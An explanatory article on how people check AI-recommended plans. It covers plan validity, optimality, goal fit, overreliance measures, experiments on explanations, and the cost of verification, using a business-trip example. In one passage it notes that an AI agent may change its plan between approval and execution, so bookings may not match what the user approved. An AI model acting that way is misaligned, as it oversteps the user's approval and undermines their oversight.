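# How people verify AI recommendations in multi-step planning tasks

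## What does it mean to verify a plan recommended by an AI?

A plan is an ordered set of actions that should lead from a starting situation to a goal. AI systems now recommend plans for tasks such as travel, deliveries and office work, and a person often still decides whether to act on them. Verifying a recommendation means checking whether it is right. Someone who accepts a plan because the system has a good record, or because the plan is confidently worded, has trusted the source without verifying the plan.

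Two fields of research are relevant to verifying a plan recommended by an AI. Automated planning, the part of computer science that deals with finding sequences of actions, has exact definitions of a correct plan. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the need to give autonomy to a wheeled robot. Research on human-AI decision-making includes experiments in which people receive advice from an AI and decide whether to follow it. Most of those experiments concern single choices, so applying their measures to plans requires some care.

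### States, actions and goals

A state is a list of the relevant facts that are true at one moment. An action turns one state into another, and its preconditions are the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet. Aiello and Georgievski use the example of a person who is inside a locked home without the keys and wants to be outside with them. Three yes-or-no facts describe each of the eight possible states: whether the person is inside, whether the door is locked, and whether the person has the keys. The plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. Unlocking the door requires the keys, so it becomes possible only after the first action.

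To check a plan of this kind, a verifier lists the facts that are true at the start and goes through the actions in order. If all of an action's preconditions are on the list, the verifier removes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and moves to the next action. In the usual notation, the current list is a state *s*, and an action *a* is applicable in *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where pre(*a*) is the set of preconditions, and del(*a*) and add(*a*) are the sets of facts removed and added.

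In the simplest planning problems, each action has exactly one outcome and nothing else changes the world. But trains run late, and a fixed list of actions can fail. A system may then follow a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state that might arise. A small policy might be to take the evening train or, if the operator cancels it, to travel at dawn and move the meeting to the afternoon.

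Now take a business trip. A traveller asks an AI system to arrange one night away for at most €390. There are five choices to make: outbound train, hotel, meeting time, site visit and return train. Each is a decision phase, one of the linked choices that make up a plan and whose options depend on earlier choices. The system proposes:

- a €45 train that arrives at 23:40
- a €140 hotel near the client's office
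- a meeting at 09:00
- a site visit at 13:00, with a hire car for €60
- an €80 train home at 17:30

The plan costs €325 in total, but it fails on the first night because the late train arrives at 23:40 and the hotel desk closes at 23:00. Checking in has the precondition that the desk is open, which the plan doesn't meet. Each step still looks sensible on its own. The late train is cheaper than the earlier one, which costs €90 and arrives at 19:30, and nothing is odd about the hotel or the next day's timetable. The error only shows when the train's arrival time is checked against the desk's hours.

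### Validity, optimality and goal fit

The traveller could ask whether the plan works, whether it is the best one, and whether it is what she wants. These questions have different answers and require different information.

A plan is valid if it works. *A Preliminary Case Study of Planning With Complex Transitions* (2021) defines this to mean that each action is applicable in the state left by the previous action, and that the final state satisfies the goal. Aiello and Georgievski use the word "plan" only for sequences that meet these conditions. The looser usage, in which a plan may be invalid, suits recommendations better because the person who receives one does not yet know whether it works.

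Whether a plan counts as valid also depends on how the task is described. If the system's data don't include a closing time for the hotel desk, an automatic check against those data will find nothing wrong with the €325 itinerary. A useful check has to use an outside source, such as the hotel's website or a phone call to the hotel.

A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less or has a higher value. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) gives an infinite cost to any sequence that misses the goal. The same reasoning applies to the €325 itinerary, whose low price doesn't matter because it misses the goal. Suppose a second hotel, with a desk open all night, charges €170. With the other bookings unchanged, there are four combinations.

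| Outbound train | Hotel | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, €45 | Desk closes at 23:00, €140 | €325 | Invalid: no check-in |
| Early, €90 | Desk closes at 23:00, €140 | €370 | Valid |
| Late, €45 | Night desk, €170 | €355 | Valid, and the cheapest that works |
| Early, €90 | Night desk, €170 | €400 | Invalid: over budget |

A traveller who notices the closing time will probably switch to the early train. Her plan is then valid but costs €15 more than it needs to. She would have to compare it with a combination that nobody has shown her to discover this, which is why checking that a plan is optimal usually takes more work than checking that it is valid.

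Goal fit is how well a plan's goal and assumptions match what the user wants. Suppose the traveller wants a proper night's sleep before the meeting but did not think to mention it. The €355 plan is valid and optimal for the request she typed, but it is the wrong plan for her because she would gladly pay the extra €15 for one that lets her sleep.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines this problem formally. A stated goal is misaligned with the true one if some sequence of actions would achieve the stated goal but not the true one. For example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, and the robot takes the nearest leaves, poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The plan achieves the stated goal with the least effort but disappoints the user.

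Mechergui and Sreedharan also argue that having the robot ask whether the user needs anything else is bound to fail, because people leave things out according to what they believe about the task and the system. For example, people don't specify that tea should be made with water because they don't imagine it made any other way. Software can test a plan against a written goal, but only the user can check it against what she left unwritten. Work on this problem generally assumes that people can recognise a satisfactory outcome even when they could not have specified it. If so, the user does better to picture the end of the plan, such as arriving at midnight and meeting at nine, than to reread her request.

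### Before, during and after

The timing of a recommendation also affects what a user can check. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane et al., 2026) notes that deciding and executing are usually separate stages in problems with a series of related decisions, and that an explanation may concern actions already taken or still to come.

An AI system may show a whole plan in advance. The traveller then sees all five choices before anyone has paid for anything. She can compare the arrival time with the desk hours, and changing the train takes only her time. This is the best time to check a plan, at least a short one. Baier and colleagues note that some plans run to hundreds or thousands of steps and are hard even to communicate.

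Other systems recommend one action at a time. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* examines software that computes a plan and suggests single actions from it. The traveller sees "book the late train" and has to respond before she sees the hotel recommendation. She can check that seats are available and that the fare is within budget, but whether she will have somewhere to sleep that night depends on steps she has not seen. If the software follows a policy, there may be no fixed list of later steps to show her.

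The third possibility is that an AI agent, a system that operates websites and other software by itself, makes all the bookings and hands over the confirmations with a trace, which is a record of its steps, reasons and screenshots. The trace may show five real, successful bookings even though the traveller will arrive to find the hotel locked. If the ticket is non-refundable, a mistake spotted at this stage is expensive to fix. As Baier and colleagues observe, an agent may also change its plan between deciding and executing, so a traveller who approved an itinerary cannot assume that the bookings match it.

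### Counting the two errors

Verification happens partly in a person's head, and experimenters mostly observe its result, which is whether the person follows the recommendation. They call this reliance. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, underreliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

Suppose a person receives 20 recommendations, of which 14 are right.

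| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 12 | 2 (underreliance) | 14 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 4 (overreliance) | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The person accepted 4 of the 6 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 67%, and rejected 2 of the 14 right ones, an underreliance rate of 14%. Reliance was appropriate in 14 of the 20 cases. Accepting all 20 without reading them would also have given 14, because the person rejected as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

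Published percentages do not always use these denominators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists a formula for overreliance that divides by the number of decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) compares totals instead, and uses "overreliance" for following an AI more often than the AI is right. The person in the table overrelied in this sense, because they accepted 16 recommendations and the AI made 14 right ones.

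A single combined score for appropriate reliance can hide how well people catch errors, which matters most for verification. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make participants better at catching errors. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

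The acceptance rate is no better a guide. Schoeffer and colleagues describe ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is correct on seven and the person follows it on seven. All ten final decisions are correct if the person rejects the three incorrect recommendations, but only four are if the person rejects three correct ones. The same acceptance rate can therefore produce anything from 40% to 100% accuracy. A person who cannot tell correct from incorrect advice and rejects 30% of it at random would average 58% accuracy (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than the 70% from accepting everything.

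Even the table of 20 doesn't show why a person accepted a right recommendation. They may have checked it, already held the same opinion, or simply accept whatever appears. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. The researchers count only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct after seeing right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that people keep after seeing wrong advice.

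This design is awkward for plans because the traveller would have to work out a whole itinerary before seeing the system's, which removes most of the reason for asking. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that it has problems for ordinary decisions too. In many real settings nobody decides alone before seeing the AI's recommendation, and people who do may anchor on their first guess.

Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting an answer in a yes-or-no task. Someone who rejects a wrong yes-or-no answer is left with the right one, but a traveller who rejects the €325 itinerary has no itinerary. She may also accept most of it and change only the train, which a count of acceptances and rejections can't record. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that researchers developed these measures mostly on classification tasks with fixed right answers.

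Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together achieve a better result than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports the standard criterion, that the team's error must be strictly lower than both the person's error alone and the AI's error alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the final decisions be better than the AI's without human involvement, which is an easier test when the person alone would have beaten the AI. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the joint result can also be something neither side proposed. This fits the trip, where the plan can draw on both the system's fare information and the traveller's knowledge of how she sleeps.

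People sometimes reach this standard. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) studied 1,626 users on three tasks and found complementary performance in every condition that paired people with an AI. It also found that explanations did not improve performance significantly more than showing the AI's confidence.

### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

Many studies ask participants how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, while verification concerns a particular recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues write that trust is "neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance". A traveller may think highly of her booking assistant and still ring the hotel to confirm, or she may distrust it and accept its itinerary without checking it because she has ten minutes before her next call.

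Schemmer and colleagues measured both trust and reliance. They asked 200 people to classify 16 hotel reviews each as genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong on half of them. As an explanation, some participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. Average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the explanations and 4.40 with them. Relative AI reliance rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and relative self-reliance barely changed. From the trust ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

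Trust and behaviour are related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who described themselves as more reliant on the system followed its advice more often (r = .425), but their self-descriptions accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Participants who used the AI's explanations tended to report more reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence, the behaviour closest to verification, tended to report less. A high reliance rating is therefore no sign that someone has checked the advice. These correlations do not show whether looking at evidence makes people warier or wary people are more likely to look at evidence.

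## When is checking a recommendation cheaper than solving the problem?

A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone who knows the rules can check a completed grid in a few minutes. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives Sudoku as an example of asymmetric verification, in which checking an answer takes far less work than producing one. A program, by contrast, can be fairly easy to write but may need a full audit to make sure it has no security flaws. In planning, checking that a plan works is usually much easier than finding one, but checking that no better plan exists can be as hard as solving the original problem.

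### Finding a plan and checking one

A verifier checks a plan's validity by going through its actions in order, so the work grows with the number of actions. The verifier can ignore every state the plan doesn't pass through.

Someone looking for a plan has no list of actions to follow and may have to search through many possible states. A task with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion (2³⁰). *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) cites Bylander's 1994 proof that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and every known method for solving them can take exponential time in the worst case.

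Planning problems are usually easier than the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that planning programs succeed in many domains, which Bylander attributed to methods tailored to each domain. A business trip with five bookings is easy for a computer to plan but laborious for a person. With six options for each booking, there are 7,776 possible itineraries (6⁵), while checking one itinerary takes five steps.

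A plan can be too long to check in practice, even if each step is easy to check. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Each move is trivial to check, but the shortest solution for 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves, and nobody would check them all. Length also limits the guarantee in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) that a computer can verify a plan in polynomial time, which applies only to plans of polynomial length.

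Optimality is harder to check. Suppose a plan has 12 actions and fewer actions are better. To show that the plan is optimal, a verifier must show that no plan with 11 or fewer actions exists. Rechecking the 12 actions doesn't help, because they contain no information about the alternatives. Deciding whether a plan exists within a given length is again PSPACE-complete in general, according to *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*. If the length is fixed, the problem becomes NP-complete, like solving Sudoku puzzles of unlimited size.

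It is much easier to show that a plan is not optimal, because one cheaper plan is enough. For example, the €355 itinerary proves that the traveller's €370 itinerary is not the cheapest.

### Explanations that let a person check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. Much research on explainable AI has tried to show faithfully how a system reached its answer. Fok and Weld think this can help developers find faults in a system, but that it matters less for a single decision than whether the person can check the result.

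In one example, an AI decides whether a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. If it answers only "yes", the person has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, and then has to solve only the mazes where the AI failed. Together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

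The path works like a certificate in complexity theory, which is evidence that makes an answer quick to check. Fok and Weld compare it to a colouring of a network's points in three colours, with no two connected points the same colour. Finding such a colouring may take exponential time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

A path through a maze is also a plan, and each move has the precondition that no wall blocks it. A recommended plan therefore contains much of what a person needs to check whether it is valid, unlike a recommended diagnosis or loan decision. But while a person can see the walls of a maze, the €325 itinerary did not include the hotel's desk hours, which were needed to check it.

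Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum. It runs from tasks where no explanation can help, such as those whose outcomes are unrelated to the available information, to problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is close to the first end because chance and unseen circumstances partly determine the outcome. An explanation between the two ends can still be useful if it makes checking easy enough, and Fok and Weld suggest that drawing 90% of the path through a maze might be sufficient. Even a complete path allows only a one-sided check, since an illegal path does not prove that the maze has no legal one.

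They also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit closest to the start by path length. They predict that drawing a path to the recommended exit would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would. This conjecture has a gap because the person can compare the three lines by eye but still has to trust that each is the shortest route to its exit. Optimality is no easier to check here than in the business trip example.

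### How well the argument fits the evidence

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanation enabled verification and the person and AI achieved complementary performance in five of them, while neither happened in 21. The five were a maze task, two question-answering tasks and two tasks with interactive explanations of multiple-choice answers.

The other three are possible exceptions. People achieved complementary performance in sentiment classification, logical reasoning and image classification, although the explanations did not let them verify the answers. Fok and Weld respond that people also did so when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

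They also accept that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious mistake. For example, if an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. They expect such cases to be rare because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis or have to diagnose the patient from scratch.

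A reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that explanations may be worth having even when they don't enable verification. In an experiment on detecting deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved participants' decisions, although Fok and Weld class this as a kind of task where explanations don't enable verification. The two findings are compatible, because explanations can improve people's decisions without making them better than the AI's.

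The list of 29 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations enabled verification, after the experiments' results were known. A better test is to vary how much effort checking takes and see whether people's behaviour changes.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that earlier explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies, in which 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong,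 its explanation showed a path that went through a wall.

The researchers varied the size of the maze, the type of explanation and the payment for a correct answer. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, some saw the path highlighted on the maze, and others read directions such as "left, up, right, up".

| Maze | Comparison | Difference in overreliance (95% credible interval) | Less overreliance with |
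|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | Exit only minus highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | No clear difference |
| 25 × 25 | Exit only minus highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | No clear difference |
| 50 × 50 | Exit only minus highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | Highlighted path |
| 25 × 25 | Highlighted path minus written directions | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) | Highlighted path |
| 50 × 50 | Highlighted path minus written directions | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) | Highlighted path |
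| 50 × 50 | 1-cent bonus minus 50-cent bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 50-cent bonus |

The differences are coefficients from statistical models, so a value of 1.74 doesn't mean 1.74 percentage points. They show the direction of each effect and how certain it is.

Without explanations, participants overrelied on the AI more in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 ones. Highlighting the path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. The researchers had also expected an effect in the medium mazes but did not find one. In an exploratory analysis, highlighting the path also improved accuracy in the largest mazes compared with showing only the exit.

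The written directions also gave a complete path, so a participant could have traced them through the maze and found the wall. But tracing them took effort, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation.

In a follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The result shows that people reject an answer when its error is obvious. The colour change would be hard to reproduce outside an experiment, because software that could detect its own illegal move could usually avoid recommending it, unless a separate program did the checking.

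The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggested exit, or fewer credits for solving one with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones. They also gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These results may not apply elsewhere, because the mazes had one right answer and low stakes, and the explanations always exposed the AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues also disclose that they first registered two studies using questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both early because the effects did not appear large. They think the longer passages were not really harder, since many participants skimmed for key words. This is plausible, but the supporting evidence still comes from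 a task chosen after another had not shown a large effect.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also argues that limitations prevent the theory from generalising to all of explainable AI. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that, in practice, developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

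### Hard to solve or hard to judge

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) report what looks like the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. In their experiment, explanations reduced overreliance on AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones.

In one study, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. In the main part of the experiment, the AI was right on 14 of 19 biographies. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people agreed without AI advice. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8. A score of 0 means everyone agreed, and 1 means the answers were split evenly among the five options. The 14 biographies used to measure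 overreliance had scores from 0.10 to 0.66, which correspond to 92% and 47% agreement.

Participants accepted wrong advice more often as the decisions became harder. On easy biographies, those who saw explanations accepted it less often than those who did not. This advantage shrank with difficulty (p = .039 for the interaction), and on the hardest biographies, participants who saw explanations accepted wrong advice more often than those who did not.

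The evidence that explanations do harm on hard decisions is weak. Zhang and colleagues also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and measured how much the AI's advice increased agreement with wrong answers. The increase did not differ significantly between people with and without explanations at any difficulty level. Accuracy showed a similar pattern to agreement, but its interaction with difficulty was not significant either (p = .118). It is safer to conclude that highlighted words stop helping when people are unsure of the answer themselves.

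The tasks in the two experiments were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one definite answer, and anyone can recognise a path that crosses a wall. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader can't tell which answer is right, and highlighting the word "research" doesn't show whether someone is a professor or a physician. In both experiments, explanations helped when people could use them to recognise a wrong answer.

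A travel plan can be difficult both because it has many connections and because it involves personal trade-offs. A clear timetable makes the connections easier to check. But whether a site visit is worth a poor night's sleep depends on the traveller, and showing how the AI weighed the options won't tell her whether it made the right choice for her.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

These experiments used highlighted paths and words. Language models now write fluent explanations in full sentences, and recent studies mostly confirm that these don't make answers easier to verify. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared written reasoning with highlighting in decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance (p = .004), while highlighting had no significant effect. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with its labels.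 The paper also notes that reading and verifying written explanations takes a lot of effort, which is consistent with the result for written directions in the mazes.

People can also trust an explanation that contains visible errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted omissions, contradictions and invented details into an AI's reasoning about moral situations. Their 800 participants often trusted the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion. A confident tone made them scrutinise it less, although their agreement and reported trust hardly changed.

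Showing more of an AI's reasoning does not reliably make its recommendations easier to check. In the formative study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in long records of a language model's reasoning felt overloaded. Some checked the reasoning against web searches or what they already knew. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI's advice, including a workflow that showed its intermediate steps. Across all conditions, the 233 participants were 66% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 70% accurate. Splitting the work into smaller checks can make each check easier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) warns that it also introduces new sources of error.

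Recent work has changed researchers' approach to the problem more than the findings. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring "error verifiability", or how well an AI's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This measure is closer to Fok and Weld's criterion than agreement rates are. Raees and Papangelis add that studies of appropriate reliance often ignore task difficulty. This is a problem because, as the maze and biography tasks show, the same type of explanation can help at one level of difficulty and make no difference at another.

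### When a check is worth its cost

Even an easy check takes time, and it isn't always worth making. A simple rule is that a check pays if

chance of an error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an itinerary contains a serious error, a check has a 0.7 chance of finding it, and finding it would save the traveller €100. The check is worth 0.2 × 0.7 × €100 = €14 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. If she values her time at €30 an hour, she can spend up to 28 minutes on it. A five-minute call to the hotel would cost her €2.50 of time and is worth making if it has a similar chance of finding the error.

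The saving from catching an error is the loss it would have caused minus the cost of fixing it. If a locked hotel would cost the traveller €130 and changing the plan costs €30, she saves €100 by finding the error in time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets out a formal model in which a worker gives a task to an AI, checks the result and redoes the task after finding an error. The expected cost is *C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ(*s*) + (1 − *p*ₐ)φ(*s*)*C*_w, where *C*ₐ is the cost of using the AI, *C*ᵥ(*s*) is the cost of checking with effort *s*, and *C*_w is the cost of doing the task oneself. The AI is right with probability *p*ₐ, and φ(*s*) is the chance that the check finds an error.

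Finding an error also helps little if the person can't produce a better answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who label images with help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the AI (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), while Blake is 50% accurate alone and reaches 55%. Their results differ because they have to label the images the AI gets wrong themselves.

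False alarms further reduce the value of checking. Suppose the traveller's check also leads her to reject 10% of sound itineraries, and replacing one costs €30. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × €30 = €2.40, which lowers the check's value from €14 to €11.60.

The bonus experiment with the mazes fits this reasoning. The AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes, so a check that always led to the right exit would have been worth an average of 12.5 cents per maze with the 50-cent bonus, but only a quarter of a cent with the 1-cent bonus. Participants could not have calculated these values exactly because the researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was, but they still overrelied on it less when the bonus was larger.

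The rule also gives a reason to check whether a plan is valid before checking whether it is the best one. Suppose the traveller already has a valid itinerary for €370 and thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan €15 cheaper exists. If such a plan exists, an hour of searching has a 50% chance of finding it. The search is therefore worth an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × €15 = €3.75, far less than the €30 her hour is worth.

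A more reliable AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the chance of a serious error falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the value of the check falls from €14 to €1.40, which is worth less than three minutes of the traveller's time. She may be right to skip it on most trips, even though the rare error would cost her as much as before. But the error rate is hard to know, because she can't infer from a long run of successful trips how the system will handle an unusual one.

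## What makes a recommendation with several phases harder to check than a single choice?

Two choices in a plan can each be sensible on their own but fail to work together. Most experiments on AI advice don't test for this kind of error because their decisions are independent. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions examines a single exchange, in which an AI makes a prediction and the user accepts or overrides it. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, point out that typical studies consist of a long series of such decisions. These decisions don't build on each other as the steps of a plan do. When people sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, for example, their answer on the third review doesn't affect the fourth.

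### What a sequence adds

*Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues' report on a 2024 research seminar, defines sequential decision-making as a series of related decisions over time. Each decision can depend on earlier ones, current observations and possible future states. One working group at the seminar used slot machines to distinguish sequential problems from separate choices. It treated repeated choices among machines with fixed odds as separate, but counted the problem as sequential if the odds drift over time, because the player then has to keep track of a changing situation.

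The 2026 overview by Baier and colleagues describes several ways sequences differ from single decisions. The most basic is that a choice affects later states, so judging it means judging what it leads to. People find this hard. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) describes a task in which people plan a cheap road trip by looking up hotel prices in the cities along the way. Prices vary most at the possible final destinations, so a good planner looks far ahead, but earlier research found that people look less far ahead than the best strategy requires.

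Expertise doesn't remove the difficulty. The seminar report gives the example of move 37 in a match won by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People first thought the move was a mistake and only later recognised it as brilliant. Although Go has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, and everyone watching could see the whole board, they could not tell a very good move from a bad one because its value depended on play that had not happened yet.

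Planning objectives are also more varied. A classifier is usually meant only to give the right label. A planning system may be meant to reach a particular final state, to get the highest total reward, or to keep to some condition throughout. Suppose a tenant asks an AI system to plan a move to another flat and wants her belongings insured at every point. If the plan leaves them uninsured for one night in a van but insured once they reach the new flat, someone who checks only the final state will miss the gap.

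The last difference is that a plan still has to be carried out after someone approves it, whereas a single label, such as "this review is fake", does not. A plan rests on a model of the world, and Baier and colleagues ask how a system should account for events that its model did not capture, such as side effects of its own actions or changes that somebody else causes. The tenant who approves a plan on Monday is approving a forecast of what the removal firm, the landlord and the electricity company will do over the following month.

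### Why highlighted inputs don't show what an action is for

Feature attribution, a common way to explain an AI's output, highlights the parts of the input that influenced the output most. Researchers have applied it to systems that choose actions. Baier and colleagues accept that it may reveal which features led to a particular action, but object that it does not show how the action contributes to the long-term objective or how the system expects to handle the consequences.

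The reason is visible in the usual formula for the value of an action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate gain from taking action *a* in state *s*. The second term is a sum over the possible next states *s*′, with the probability of each multiplied by *V*(*s*′), the value of continuing from that state. Feature attribution shows how the choice of action depends on the features of the present state *s*, but the purpose of an action is usually to reach certain future states, which are covered by the second term.

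Suppose the system recommends that the tenant give notice on her old flat today, and highlights today's date and her current rent. Giving notice today is meant to end the old lease just as the new one begins, so that she doesn't pay two rents. The highlights don't show her this, or what happens if the new landlord withdraws. She could see that both highlighted facts are relevant and still not know whether the advice is safe to follow.

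Planning researchers have long used another kind of explanation, the causal link, which connects an action to the later action that needs its result. For example, hiring the van lets the tenant empty the old flat, which she must do before she can hand back the keys. With this link, she can check whether the van comes before the handover.

### Five features that make the check larger

Five structural features account for much of the difference in how hard plans are to check: dependence between steps, length, irreversibility, competing goals and uncertain outcomes.

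When steps depend on each other, one step can make another right or wrong, as with the late train and the hotel desk. This also makes errors harder to fix. If the tenant's van comes on 30 June and her new lease starts on 1 July, she can book the van a day later. But she may then be unable to hand back the old flat on time, so she has to check the correction too. Correcting a wrong label on a hotel review doesn't require this second check, because no other step depends on the label.

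A longer plan has more steps to check, and checking them takes more patience. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers who used AI coding agents focused on the "happy path", in which everything works, and did little analysis of the agent's process or output. The finding doesn't prove that length was the cause, but a reviewer who follows only the happy path through a long plan will miss the places where it could fail.

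An irreversible step has to be checked before it is taken. Once the tenant gives notice, the landlord may let the flat to someone else, and she can't undo this if she notices an error a week later. Single choices can be irreversible too, but an irreversible step in a plan may also depend on later phases. Before giving notice, the tenant should know that she can sign the new lease, find a van and move in on time, although the plan lists these later. She therefore can't check the plan just by approving each step when she comes to it.

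When a plan has competing goals, it can be unclear what counts as an error. A weekday van is cheaper but uses a day of the tenant's leave, so whether choosing it is a mistake depends on how much she values that day. One phase of a plan can also use up what another saves, so she has to judge the total. Baier and colleagues list multiple objectives among the things that make a solution hard to communicate, and add that even its purpose may be hard to convey.

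Each step with an uncertain outcome multiplies the number of situations a plan has to handle. If each step can go two ways, there are 32 possible sequences of outcomes after five steps and 1,048,576 after 20. Nobody would check them all, so a reviewer has to decide which failures are likely or serious enough to consider. The result is also a poor guide to whether the recommendation was right, because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed.

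The seminar report separates uncertainty about the environment from uncertainty in the algorithm. Some planning programs sample possible futures at random, so they may recommend different actions when run twice on the same input. A user who asks again and gets a different answer learns that the recommendation can vary, but not which answer is better.

### How errors add up

A longer plan gives a reviewer more chances to miss an error. As a hypothetical example, suppose each step of a plan is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer catches 70% of wrong steps, and both happen independently from one step to the next. The chance that a given step is wrong and goes unnoticed is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so the chance that a plan of *n* steps has at least one undetected error is 1 − 0.985ⁿ.

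| Steps | Plan contains a wrong step | An undetected error remains | Pairs of steps that may conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 7.3% | 10 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 26% | 190 |

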